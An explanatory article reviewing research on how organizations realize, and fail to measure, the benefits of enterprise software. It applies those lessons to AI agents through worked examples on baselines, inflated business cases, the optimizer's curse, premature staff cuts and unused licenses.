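# What research on enterprise software benefits shows about measuring the value of AI agents

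## How software spending is supposed to become value

Enterprise software is software that an organization buys or builds to run its work, such as accounting, planning or customer-management systems. Organizations expect benefits from it, like lower costs or faster service, and usually set these out in a business case, a document that justifies an investment by weighing its expected benefits against its expected costs. For about forty years, researchers and auditors have asked how much of the expected benefit organizations get, and have found that many organizations do not know. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The older research shows how such expectations fail and why the failures are so hard to see.

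Benefits realization, also called benefits management, means organizing and managing so that an organization actually obtains the potential benefits of a technology. Pervan and Lin, in *IS/IT Benefits Realisation and Management in Large Australian Organisations*, trace the definition to work by Ward and Griffiths in 1996. The key word is "potential", because a working system makes certain benefits possible but does not guarantee that anyone will obtain them.

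### Delivering a system and obtaining benefits

Organizations have mostly judged software projects by whether the system arrived on time, within budget and to specification. A project manager can check all three on the day the system goes live. Benefits are harder to check because they take longer to appear, occur in departments the project team does not run, and depend on people who may never have asked for the system. Organizations therefore tend to rely on the delivery measures instead. Pervan and Lin collected reasons why organizations fail to monitor benefits, and one was that the project had gone to plan, so further checking seemed unnecessary.

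In *Unlocking Sustained Business Value from IT Investments*, Peppard and Ward (2005) cite a 1998 survey of enterprise resource planning (ERP) projects, which put functions such as finance, purchasing and production onto one shared system. The survey counted 89% of the projects as successful, meaning that the software worked and the project came in close to its time and cost forecasts, but only 25% had achieved the intended business benefits. At least 64% of the projects were therefore counted as successful without achieving those benefits. Peppard and Ward don't report the number of projects or how long after launch the survey took place. They also argue that performance often dips at first and that returns can take years, so some of the projects may have been surveyed before their benefits appeared.

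The same article describes a manufacturer that installed the same vendor's package twice. The first time, the IT department led the project with little knowledge of the relevant business functions. It used the package to automate existing processes, paid for alterations to the software, and left the old, mainly manual system running, which staff continued to use. The company incurred costs but got no benefits. The second time, a newly recruited manager who knew the business function led the project. The company changed its procedures, barely altered the software, and withdrew the old system so everyone had to switch. The benefits exceeded expectations. Since the package was the same, the software cannot explain the difference. It is harder to say what does, because the second team had a new leader, a new approach and the memory of the first failure.

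### The chain from spending to performance

Soh and Markus (1995), in *How IT Creates Business Value*, gave a general account of where benefits get lost. Studies of whether spending on information technology (IT) improved company performance had produced mixed results, and much of the thinking behind them assumed that more spending should improve performance more. Soh and Markus preferred a process theory, in which each step is necessary for the next but doesn't guarantee it. An organization has to spend money to get a system, and needs the system before it can see any effects from it, but it can spend the money and never get the system. In such a theory, the outcome also depends on chance and on the order of events.

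They worked backward from the outcome and arrived at a chain with three links. Spending produces IT assets, appropriate use of those assets produces effects on the organization (which they call "impacts"), and those effects may improve performance. A hypothetical retailer that buys software to forecast demand can illustrate the chain.

The retailer first has to turn money into assets. Soh and Markus count useful applications, the infrastructure beneath them, and the skill of the people who use them as assets. If the planners cannot read a forecast, the retailer has bought only part of what it needs. Spending can fail to produce these assets because of what they call process losses. Management may pick the wrong project or run the right one badly, and office politics or outside vendors can divert the money.

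Next, people have to use the assets well. According to Soh and Markus, good use can lead to new products or services, redesigned processes, better decisions and more flexible coordination. At the retailer, planners would have to order stock according to the forecast. But people keep some discretion over whether to use a system even when told to, and a planner with fifteen years of experience may well keep relying on a private spreadsheet. Soh and Markus also argue that some threshold of use is necessary before any effect appears, but that use beyond it need not add anything, and that bad use can undo the gains. For example, a manager who pulls every available report may end up with too much information to make a decision.

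Even if the planners follow the forecasts and the retailer holds less unsold stock, its performance may not improve, because the last link depends on the market. If rivals installed similar software a year earlier, competition may force the retailer to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. The retailer would then be more productive and its customers better off, but its profit would be unchanged. This link also depends on timing, luck, and how competitors and customers react, none of which the firm controls.

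Because every link has to hold, moderate failure rates compound. If each of the three links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of investments would improve performance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Soh and Markus give no such numbers, and the real rates are unknown.

The chain is best treated as a list of the places where value can be lost. Soh and Markus had only begun to test it, and they found that methods for testing process theories were not well established. They thought researchers knew a good deal about the first and last links but very little about the middle one, use. *Business Value Creation from IT Investments*, a later paper on IT governance, argues that the model does too little to connect a spending proposal to the objectives of the business. Keyes-Pearce (2005), in *IT Value Management in Leading Firms*, studied five firms that led their industries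 in online trade between businesses, and found that they did not manage the value of IT in the way the model describes. This is evidence against the model as a description of what managers do, but only weak evidence against its causal claim, since a firm that ignores whether its staff use a system still depends on their using it.

### Five principles and seven questions

Peppard, Ward and Daniel (2007), in *Managing the Realization of Business Benefits from IT Investments*, start with objectives, which Soh and Markus leave in the background. Their method, which came out of more than ten years of research at Cranfield School of Management in England, rests on five principles. First, IT has no inherent value, because owning it brings only costs and the benefits come from using it effectively. Second, benefits arise when the technology lets people do things differently. Third, only business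 managers and users (and sometimes customers and suppliers) can produce the benefits, because only they can change how they work. Fourth, every IT project has outcomes, but not all of them are benefits, and some do serious harm. Fifth, benefits need active management, which has to continue after the technical work ends, until the benefits have appeared or clearly will not.

The principle about managers and users has the most awkward consequences, because it implies that the IT department and the project team cannot be responsible for the benefits of a system they deliver. A project team can give a salesperson a better list of customers, but it cannot make the salesperson visit them. The sales manager has to be responsible for that. In many organizations, that manager regards the system as an IT project and would prefer to leave it to IT.

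To turn the principles into a plan, Peppard and colleagues have IT staff and business managers answer seven questions together before anyone approves the money:

1. Why must the organization improve?
2. Which improvements are necessary or possible? The main stakeholders have to agree on them, and they become the objectives of the investment.
3. What benefits will each stakeholder get if the organization meets those objectives, and how will it measure each one?
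4. Who owns each benefit and will answer for its delivery?
5. What has to change for each benefit to appear?
6. Who will make sure that each change happens?
7. How and when can people make the changes, given what each group is able to take on?

None of the seven questions is about what the software should do. The fourth introduces the benefit owner, a named manager responsible both for whether a particular benefit appears and for the value the business case puts on it. The second responsibility matters because surveys in which managers admitted to overstating benefits to win approval suggest that people readily promise large benefits when they will not have to deliver them. One large British bank in the article made its managers personally sign the business case for each benefit, then included the benefits in their future targets.

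### Building the network backward

The answers go into a diagram called the benefits dependency network, with the objectives and benefits on the right, the changes in how people work in the middle, and the technology on the left. Peppard and colleagues call these the ends, the ways and the means. The team normally fills in the diagram from right to left, so that it includes only the changes needed to produce the benefits and only the technology needed to make those changes.

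The main example is a large European paper manufacturer that sold paper and packaging materials through distributors to printers, large corporations and packaging makers. It relied heavily on marketing campaigns in which it mailed samples to customers, then visited or phoned them. It ran about 50 campaigns a year to 6,000 customers, at a total cost of about 20 million euros. The company was considering a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which keeps records of customers and the company's dealings with them. Central IT staff and the sales and marketing managers from the company's 15 countries built the network in a series of workshops.

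The company started with two objectives. It wanted to make advertising and promotion more effective, and to increase the volume and value of sales, especially to new customers. It defined the effectiveness of advertising and promotion as the ratio of the sales revenue they generated to the money spent on them. Defining effectiveness as a ratio is useful because the company then knows in advance which two numbers it will have to collect.

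The team moved from the objectives to the benefits it expected: less money wasted on mailings and samples to irrelevant customers, higher response rates, more follow-up of the leads that campaigns generated, and more leads converted into sales. For each benefit, it then identified the business changes, meaning what people would have to do differently permanently. One of these changes was for salespeople to spend more of their time on leads who might become high-value customers.

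Business changes usually have prerequisites, which Peppard and colleagues call enabling changes. Most of them happen only once. At the paper company, they included training staff on the new system, redefining the customer segments, and agreeing on a new way to manage sales accounts so that rewards would reflect the extra attention given to new or high-value customers. That last change is easy to leave out of a software project, but a salesperson whose pay depends on existing accounts has good reason to ignore even an accurate list of promising new customers.

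The team turns to the technology only after this. In one path through the finished network, the company wants more leads to become sales, so salespeople must spend time on the right leads. They will do this only if the company trains them and rewards them for it, and they can do it only if a system records who responded to a campaign and uses that record to direct them. Once the paths are in place, the team chooses a measure for each benefit, makes someone responsible for each benefit and each change, and sets dates.

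The exercise also made the company look at why its campaigns worked badly. Marketing staff struggled to select relevant customers from a poorly structured database. Follow-up and the recording of responses were inconsistent. Lines of business did not coordinate, so some customers received too many mailings while others heard nothing for long periods. Most campaigns ran late. Sales and marketing blamed each other. Nobody measured how many mailings were wasted, although cutting that waste was one of the main benefits the company sought.

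Much of this required little technology. The company put all campaigns through a common planning process supported by simple software, and found that it could save about 40% of the direct costs of its advertising and promotion. The first year's savings came from new working habits and extensions to existing systems, and response levels did not change. In another of the article's cases, a British health trust was considering a new system to allocate beds across five hospitals. Building the network revealed that all five already used the same system, but in different ways. The trust made their practices consistent, which raised capacity by 15%, and did not buy the new system.

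Peppard and colleagues call this kind of work problem-based: the organization knows what is wrong and can set a target for fixing it. Raising sales was different because nobody could say beforehand how much extra revenue would follow. The paper company needed completely new systems, had to tie part of the sales staff's pay to visits dictated by campaign responses, and had to keep existing customers content by telephone while the salespeople were elsewhere. For such innovation, where a new technology seems to offer an opportunity of uncertain size, Peppard and colleagues reverse the usual direction. The team starts on the left with the technology and must run a pilot to establish the size of the benefits and the changes they require before anyone sets the objectives.

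### The pilot, and what to compare it with

The company piloted the new approach for four months and compared the results with those of the same campaign run the traditional way in a different country. After allowing for the pilot staff's extra effort and enthusiasm, sales in the pilot were at least 20% higher.

This example involves a baseline and a counterfactual, two ideas that recur throughout the measurement of software benefits. A baseline is performance measured before the technology arrives. A counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the technology. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so an evaluator has to approximate it, as the paper company did with the comparison country.

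The company needed both a baseline and a comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pilot country sold 110 units in the last campaign before the pilot and 132 during it, while the comparison country went from 100 to 110. Pilot sales would be 20% above the comparison country's, but the pilot country was already 10% ahead. Its sales grew by 20% while the other country's grew by 10%, which leaves about 9% to attribute to the new way of working (1.20 ÷ 1.10 = 1.09). An evaluator with a baseline but no comparison would credit the system with the whole 20% growth, including the part that would have happened anyway.

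Peppard and colleagues do not give earlier sales for either country or explain how the company worked out its allowance for enthusiasm, so the reader cannot repeat this calculation with the real numbers. It is still a better test than most software gets. The results of the full rollout are weaker evidence. Campaign-based sales rose in the first year after implementation and by a further 12 million euros in the second, but the article gives no comparison for those years, and a good market for paper would have produced similar figures.

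Official advice on AI now follows the same discipline. The Government Analysis Function's *New guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions*, a notice for analysts in the British civil service, treats evaluation as necessary to know what AI systems achieve compared with the status quo. An office without the new system would still hire, learn and fix its procedures, so the fair comparison is with that office as it would be today, not as it was when the project began.

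### The bank that met its targets

The same article describes a bank that also bought a CRM system. The bank expected much the same benefits as the paper company: keeping more customers, selling each of them more products, turning more leads into sales and running cheaper campaigns. The project team used these expectations to calculate the return. The system arrived on time, on budget and to specification. Three years later, the bank had spent $10 million and seen few of the benefits.

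According to Peppard and colleagues, the bank knew what it wanted but not how to get it. It concentrated on deploying the technology as fast as it could and never identified the many changes that individuals and groups would have to make in their work. A benefits dependency network for the project would have shown objectives and benefits on the right and technology on the left, with almost no changes in work between them. In Soh and Markus's terms, the bank turned its spending into IT assets but did not turn those assets into IT impacts. The project would still have passed the usual three tests throughout.

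Two cases chosen by a method's developers do not prove that the method works, and other differences between the companies may matter. Three years may also be a short time for a system of this kind. Peppard and Ward mention a British bank whose response rates to marketing campaigns rose from 2% to more than 40%, but not until three years after it began. The contrast does show that a list of benefits and a working system can both exist without any connection between them. Researchers can also use the network to find this gap afterward. In *When Planned IS/IT Project Benefits Are Not Realized*, Coombs used an extended version to diagnose an underperforming finance system at an English city council, based on project documents and interviews. Coombs concluded that the planned benefits had not appeared because the council paid too little attention to the technical and organizational conditions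 that helped or blocked the change.

### What is different about an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. An accounting package gives a clerk a screen for matching an invoice to an order, whereas an agent may open the invoice, look up the order, write to the supplier about a discrepancy and prepare the payment. Many organizations start with the technology and have no settled objective for it. Peppard and colleagues advise organizations in this position to run a pilot before promising benefits. Three features of agents affect how an organization should measure the result. Each has some precedent in older software, but together they change which parts of measurement are difficult.

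An AI agent does work itself, whereas with conventional software the middle link of the chain depended on people. If planners ignored a forecast, nothing happened. An agent can complete a thousand tasks overnight without any employee logging in, so employee usage no longer shows whether the software is doing anything. The number of tasks it completes doesn't show whether anyone needed them. The natural unit to measure is a finished task that, after someone has checked and corrected it, meets the standard the organization would accept from a person. People still have to change how they work, but in different ways. Someone must decide which tasks to hand over, how closely to check them, and what the staff who used to do them will do now.

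Suppliers often charge for agents by use. Older business software typically has a fee per user, which stays the same however much that person uses it. The bill for an agent may instead depend on how many tasks it runs or how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) it processes, so the cost rises with use even when tasks fail. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks at 50 cents each, an employee who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, and 700 attempts pass. The supplier charges $500 and the checking costs about $3,330, so each usable result costs roughly $5.50, eleven times the supplier's price per attempt. A business case that compared the benefit of a completed task with the 50-cent price would understate the cost, and even the $5.50 excludes the cost of fixing the 300 failures.

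An agent's behavior also changes when the model underneath it changes. Suppliers update conventional software too, but a matching rule in an accounting package normally gives the same answer after an update unless someone has changed the rule. A new model may handle the same invoice differently even though no visible feature has changed, and it may do better on some kinds of task and worse on others. A pilot therefore measures only the version it tested. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through a four-month trial, the result mixes two systems and may describe neither. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the British government publishes, has separate sections on establishing a baseline and on evaluating interventions that keep evolving. For an agent, the two tasks overlap. The organization needs a baseline from before the agent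 arrived, a record of which model was running when, and a fixed set of tasks to rerun after each model change.

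## Business cases that overstate benefits

The business case usually contains the first numerical estimate of what new software will achieve. A committee reads it to decide whether to fund the project, and a reviewer may read it two years later to find out whether the money was well spent. Only the committee can turn the project down, so authors tend to write for the committee.

At a hypothetical company, a committee approves only projects that pay for themselves within two years. The finance department wants a $600,000 system for 25 clerks. The project team privately expects the system to save each clerk four hours a week, which at $40 an hour over 50 weeks comes to $200,000 a year. The system would take three years to pay for itself, so the committee would reject it. If the team claims six hours instead, the annual benefit rises to $300,000 and the project qualifies. Nobody has timed the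 clerks' current work, so the committee can't dispute the claim.

Suppose the system then saves exactly four hours, as the team expected. That is a third less than the figure in the business case, but the shortfall comes from the company's approval rule, not the software. A reviewer would probably not even find the shortfall, because no one can establish the four hours without a baseline, and the team never wrote down its honest forecast.

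The habit also spreads. Once the committee learns that teams add half to their figures, it starts to discount them, so a team that expects $300,000 and writes $300,000 may lose its funding. Honest teams then have to inflate their figures to be believed.

### What organizations reported about their own practice

The best-known evidence that business cases overstate benefits comes from a 1994 survey of British industry. *Evaluation and realisation of IS/IT benefits* (Ward, Taylor and Bond, 1996) reports replies from 60 organizations, with 47% of respondents admitting that they overstated benefits to win approval. With so few replies, sampling error alone could move that figure by about 13 percentage points either way. Some respondents may also have overstated benefits without admitting it, and the figure doesn't show how many business cases each organization inflated or by how much.

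In the same questionnaire, very few of the organizations reported having a comprehensive process for managing the delivery of benefits, and many thought their methods for making sure that benefits were properly identified and obtained were far from satisfactory. An inflated forecast was therefore unlikely to be checked systematically after the money was spent.

About ten years later, Ward, De Hertogh and Viaene (2007), in *Managing Benefits from IS/IT Investments*, repeated the exercise in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. More organizations had adopted formal methods and some structured practices, but most still had much to improve. Formal methods alone do not prevent overstatement, because a team can still enter an inflated estimate in a standard template.

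The Australian evidence is similar. Pervan and Lin studied large organizations in research that appeared as a working paper in 2000 and led to a journal article in 2003. They found that the organizations made some use of formal techniques to evaluate investments but were less formal about managing and obtaining the benefits afterward. Some held formal reviews and made particular people responsible for benefits, while others did so loosely or not at all.

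In three studies spread over more than a decade, organizations took more care over approving projects than over checking their results. All three studies rely on self-reports by organizations. They are reasonable evidence about practice, but they cannot establish how far benefits fell short of forecasts, because most of the organizations had no records needed to calculate this.

### Deliberate overstatement and honest optimism

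The team that changed four hours to six did so knowingly, but other teams write six hours because they believe it. They imagine the new system working as designed, with trained clerks and clean data, and don't allow for a month when half the suppliers' invoices arrive in the wrong format.

Psychologists have found this kind of optimism even where people have little reason to lie. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average they predicted about 34 days and took about 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. People plan around the steps they can foresee and don't allow for unforeseen interruptions. The study covered forecasts of time, but the same mistake is easy to make when forecasting software benefits.

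The two causes need different remedies. Making managers sign for the benefits they promise, as the British bank described by Peppard and colleagues did, should discourage them from promising savings they don't expect. It does much less to restrain optimistic managers, who will sign because they believe their forecasts. The usual remedy for optimism is to base the forecast on what similar projects achieved rather than on the details of the plan. An organization can do this only if it recorded what its earlier projects achieved, and the surveys suggest that few did.

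### The optimizer's curse

A company can be disappointed by the project it chooses even when its estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that if a decision-maker takes such estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option should on average turn out to be worth less than its estimate. A high estimate can come from a good project or from an error in the project's favor, so picking the highest estimate partly selects for such errors.

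Suppose a company compares ten projects, each of which is truly worth 100 (thousand dollars, say). Its analysts do not know this. They estimate each value separately, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30, so about two-thirds of their estimates fall between 70 and 130. Any single estimate has only a 16% chance of exceeding 130, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. In the statistical table *Expected values of normal order statistics*, the largest of ten draws lies on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking project will therefore appear, on average, to be worth

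100 + 30 × 1.539 ≈ 146.

The company funds it and receives 100, nearly a third less than promised. Nobody lied, and the analysts' ten estimates were right on average. The estimates for the nine rejected projects would have averaged about 95, slightly less than their true value.

The gap widens as the company considers more proposals. The winner would appear to be worth 117 with two proposals, 135 with five, and 151 with fourteen. With 30 proposals, the gap reaches about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, so the winner would appear to be worth about 160.

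The effect is weaker when projects differ in true value, as real ones do, because the project that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But the difference is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the results of the original article's three-option simulation after a reader found an error. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. In the units of the example, three projects whose true values are 30 apart would still produce an average disappointment of 16.

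Choosing the proposal with the highest estimate also favors teams that inflate their numbers. Suppose that five of the ten teams are honest and the other five each add 20 to their estimates. The highest estimate will be an inflated one about three-quarters of the time, rather than half. An organization that reviews only the business cases it approved will therefore find more exaggeration than is typical of its staff.

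Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the company states what projects of this kind are usually worth and how much they vary. It then moves each new estimate toward that usual value, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

usual value + w × (estimate − usual value),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimating error. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

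Suppose projects are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A proposal for a novel system has an estimate of 146 and an error of 30. Its weight w is 900 ÷ (900 + 900), or 0.5, so its adjusted value is 123. A proposal to extend a system the company knows well has an estimate of 130 and an error of 10. Its weight is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9, so its adjusted value is 127. After the adjustment, the extension is the better choice. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the projects are otherwise alike, the adjustment does not change the ranking, but it still gives the company a more realistic number to budget for.

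Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is not obvious where the "usual value" should come from. A company would naturally base it on the benefits its earlier projects delivered, so the missing records are a problem here too. Without them, a company can still reduce its highest estimates, which is better than leaving them unchanged, but it has to guess by how much.

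Selection inflates only the winning proposals, whereas padding and optimism inflate the losing ones too. An organization can't test for this difference directly, because it never builds the rejected projects and so has no results to compare with their forecasts. It can instead look at projects that had no competition, such as a system required by a change in the law. If their benefits also fall well short of the forecast, selection cannot be the reason.

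### Why costs are better documented than benefits

Cost forecasts go wrong too, and researchers have large samples of them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, most of them run by American public agencies. The average overrun was 27%, a figure that describes hardly any of the projects. One in six overran by 200% on average, meaning that it cost three times its budget. If both figures are simple averages, the rest must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

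In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) later examined 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which most values are small but extreme ones are far more common than in a normal distribution. They suggest that the extremes arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part forces changes in others. They reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation. Adding 20% to a budget as a precaution therefore covers an ordinary overrun but gives a company little protection against a ruinous one.

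No comparable body of evidence exists for benefits, mainly because costs are much easier to observe. Suppliers send invoices, which accountants record and auditors check even if nobody is evaluating the project. The counterfactual is also simple, because a company that had not bought the system would have paid nothing for it. Benefits don't come with invoices, and measuring them requires both a baseline and an estimate of the counterfactual.

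Cost records often leave out the hours that staff in other departments spend on testing and training, and an organization that revises its budget halfway through a project can erase an overrun from the record. But most projects have no corresponding record of benefits at all, so an organization can know exactly how much a system went over budget without knowing whether it was worth buying.

### Staff cuts based on expected AI gains

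Some organizations have acted on the forecasts in their AI business cases before the technology delivered any benefits. The Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) reports a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Only 2% of organizations had made large staff cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of gains.

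The "thirty times" in the title appears to compare unlike figures. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the underlying report and says that 60% of organizations had cut staff, or planned to, in anticipation of AI. Dividing 60% by 2% gives thirty, but the 2% counts only large cuts, while the 60% appears to include cuts of any size, some of which had not yet happened. A like-for-like ratio could be much lower, though a wide gap would probably remain.

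The sponsor also has an interest in the findings. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* notes that the research was paid for by Scaled Agile, which sells training and methods for organizing software work. One of the report's main conclusions is that organizations do better with AI when they train their people and measure results. Among organizations still running unmeasured pilots, 4% reported a great deal of value, compared with 18% of those that had put AI into production without assessing it, 44% of those that measured results after implementation, and 85% of those that formally reported the value to leaders or outsiders. Measurement may well help, but companies with good results are also more eager to report them to their boards. In addition, the executives were rating their own organizations.

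Other surveys give different rates of job cuts. Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* reports that 48% of firms have cut staff because of AI. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes a Gartner study in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, and the reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. The rates are hard to compare because each depends on what the survey question counted as a cut and as a cause. The lack of correlation is more informative, because if companies were mostly cutting jobs that AI had already made unnecessary, those with cuts should tend to show better returns.

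Cutting staff before an AI agent is in use also ruins the measurement of its benefits. Imagine an insurer with 50 people who settle 10,000 claims a month, or 200 each. In January it expects an agent to take over much of the work, so it lets ten people go. The remaining 40 work late and skip some checks, and they settle 8,400 claims a month, or 210 each. The insurer starts using the agent in June, and by December the team is settling 9,600 a month, or 240 each.

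The insurer's records show that output has risen 14% since May. Compared with the previous year, output is down 4% but output per person is up 20%. None of these figures measures the agent's effect, because May was an abnormal month with an exhausted team and the previous year's team was bigger. Nobody knows what the 40 staff would have managed by December without the agent, since they might have found better ways of working or started to resign. The people who left may also have been the ones who knew how long a difficult claim should take.

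The insurer has saved ten salaries since January. For five months, those savings came from employing fewer people, which it could have done without an agent, but it will be tempted to count them as a benefit of AI. The business case will seem accurate because the insurer itself made the staff cuts it had forecast.

A hiring freeze distorts the baseline in a similar way, but more slowly. Staff leave one at a time and nobody replaces them, so no single date separates "before" from "after", and the baseline drifts for months before anyone records it. The insurer could have avoided most of this problem by measuring a normal quarter before it changed anything and introducing the agent in only part of an intact team.

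Early job cuts may even change how well the agent works. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of employee reviews, company accounts, and announcements of layoffs and AI investments. They argue that layoffs in the name of AI make employees feel worse about it, that those feelings are among the strongest predictors of productivity in firms that use AI, and that the damage offsets any expected gain. Some employers have already refilled jobs they had cut. HCAMag cites research by Careerminds, an outplacement firm, in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. A business case that counted those salaries as permanent savings was wrong, and it probably left out the cost of rehiring.

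### Projects abandoned over unclear value

Vague business cases cause different harm from inflated ones. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), published on November 17, attributes the abandonment to unclear business value, although 85% of respondents said they were prepared to scale up AI agents. A day later, Hale's *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (2026) reported in TechRadar that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, apparently drawing on the same survey. An unclear goal means the organization never decided what the agent was for, whereas an agent whose value was unclear may have done its job without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

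SnapLogic sells software for connecting business systems, so it gains if companies conclude that their AI projects need better foundations. *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026), from its competitor Jitterbit, seems to contradict SnapLogic's result, reporting that 78% of AI projects deliver real business value. Both results can be true, because SnapLogic counted companies and Jitterbit counted projects. If each project has a 78% chance of success and a company runs three, the chance that at least one fails is 53% (1 − 0.78³). Jitterbit's respondents had an average of 28 agents, and a company that dropped one of 28 would still be in SnapLogic's 54%. That 54% is therefore weak evidence that agents in general disappoint.

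Pressure from competitors may help explain why goals are so often unclear. Orgvue (2026), which sells organizational planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision makers at medium and large organizations, and 57% said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. Keeping up with competitors does not specify a benefit that anyone could later look for, though it may be a sensible motive. In the same survey, 35% of organizations had seen AI projects fail and another 43% had projects stuck in pilot. A pilot without a goal has no natural end, because no result would count as success or failure.

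### Investments whose benefits nobody can state yet

Some people would object that this asks too much of a new technology, because nobody can predict what an agent will be worth in a job that no agent has done before. A company that demands a precise figure, they would say, will either get an invented one or never try anything new. Snowflake, which sells data software, takes this view in *From Pilot to Profit*. The executives in its survey expected about 41% of the agent projects they sponsored to fail over the next three years, and Snowflake treats abandoned pilots as iterations toward something that works.

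The objection is right about the forecast, and Peppard and colleagues accept this when they advise companies to pilot an innovation before promising benefits from it. But a company that cannot predict the final benefit can still decide what it wants to learn next, how much it will spend to find out, and which result would make it stop. A series of such tests can replace the single large promise.

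Running a pilot before committing the full sum can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Suppose an agent would cost $400,000 to develop and introduce, and has a 30% chance of being worth $1 million and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Committing the whole sum at once loses $100,000 on average (0.3 × $1,000,000 − $400,000). If the first $50,000 instead pays for a pilot that shows whether the agent is worth $1 million, and the company spends the other $350,000 only if it is, the average result is a gain of $145,000 (0.3 × $650,000 − $50,000). A real pilot would be less conclusive, so the advantage would be smaller. The company would also be right to abandon 70% of such projects, which is another reason not to read a high rate of abandonment as failure.

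For an agent that drafts replies to customer complaints, the company might begin with 500 old complaints and require that experienced staff accept at least 70% of the drafts without major changes. If the agent passes, the company could give it to a randomly chosen half of the complaints team for three months and require that the average time per complaint, including checking, be at least 15% lower than in the other half. Only then would the company write a conventional business case, which would include a baseline, a comparison group and a measured saving. The company has to write down each pass mark and spending limit before the test starts. Otherwise, it can always call a disappointing pilot a learning exercise and extend it for another three months.

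Staged tests have weaknesses too. Forrester found that nearly half of decision-makers expect AI to pay for itself within a year and only 14% commit to a three-year horizon, so companies may expect early tests to show financial returns before any are possible. An early stage should measure something that should already be visible, such as the quality of the drafts. The optimizer's curse also applies to pilots. If a company runs ten and expands the one with the best result, its choice again depends partly on luck, so it should rerun the winner on fresh work and use the second result in the business case.

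## Licenses bought and never used

After a committee approves a business case, someone has to decide how many licenses to buy. A license is the right to use a program on the supplier's terms, and an organization may need one for every user, every computer or every employee. Shelfware is the industry's term for software that an organization has paid for but rarely or never uses. It produces no benefits, however good the business case was. Finding it ought to be easy, because it only takes counting.

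Counting unused licenses requires the number bought and the number used, which are usually recorded in different places. A hospital might pay for 4,000 licenses for a scheduling program. Its purchasing department would have a contract for 4,000, and its IT department would have a list of 3,600 computers with the program installed. If only 2,200 people opened the program last month, neither record would show it, and the hospital wouldn't know it was paying for 1,800 idle licenses.

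### Two checks at nine federal agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. For *Federal Software Licenses* (2024), GAO examined the five most widely used sets of licenses at each of nine agencies. It checked whether the agency tracked how many licenses were in use and whether it regularly compared that number with its purchase records. The comparison shows whether the agency has bought too many licenses, which wastes money, or too few, which can break the supplier's terms and lead to extra fees.

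None of the nine agencies fully passed either check. Six partly tracked use, and five partly made the comparison. The Departments of Agriculture, Housing and Urban Development, and Veterans Affairs could not show that they did either. A partial pass often covered only one or two suppliers. For example, the Department of Energy reconciled its Microsoft and Adobe licenses every year but not those from its other three main suppliers.

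"Most widely used" is misleading because the agencies ranked suppliers by the number of licenses installed, and people may never open an installed program.

Agriculture officials told the auditors that the department's component offices calculated exactly how many licenses they needed, so the department did not buy too many. The officials could not produce a review confirming this for any of the five suppliers. Six of the nine agencies had not developed and implemented procedures for the two checks, and the other three had procedures but did not follow them consistently.

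The audit does not show how many licenses were idle, and some agencies may have bought about the right number. GAO also chose agencies that spent a large share of their IT budgets on software, so they may not be typical. But when agencies did check, they found errors in both directions. The State Department was about to spend $1 million on Java, a programming product, when it learned that its Oracle licenses already included it. The Social Security Administration counted its own server needs and found that Microsoft's figures were too low. Accepting those figures would have left the agency short of licenses and cost it another $8.8 million.

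Some inspectors general, the watchdogs for individual agencies, have estimated how much money was wasted. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had spent about $15 million over five years on unused licenses. NASA had no central tool for tracking licenses, although federal policy required one.

### What a bundle conceals

An agency that completed both checks could still miss waste inside a bundle, a set of products sold under one agreement. Suppose a bundle of email, video calls and diagramming software costs $40 per person. Everyone uses the email, so every license counts as active, even if only one person in 20 ever uses the diagramming software. The agency also cannot work out what it would save by dropping that software, because it has no separate price for it.

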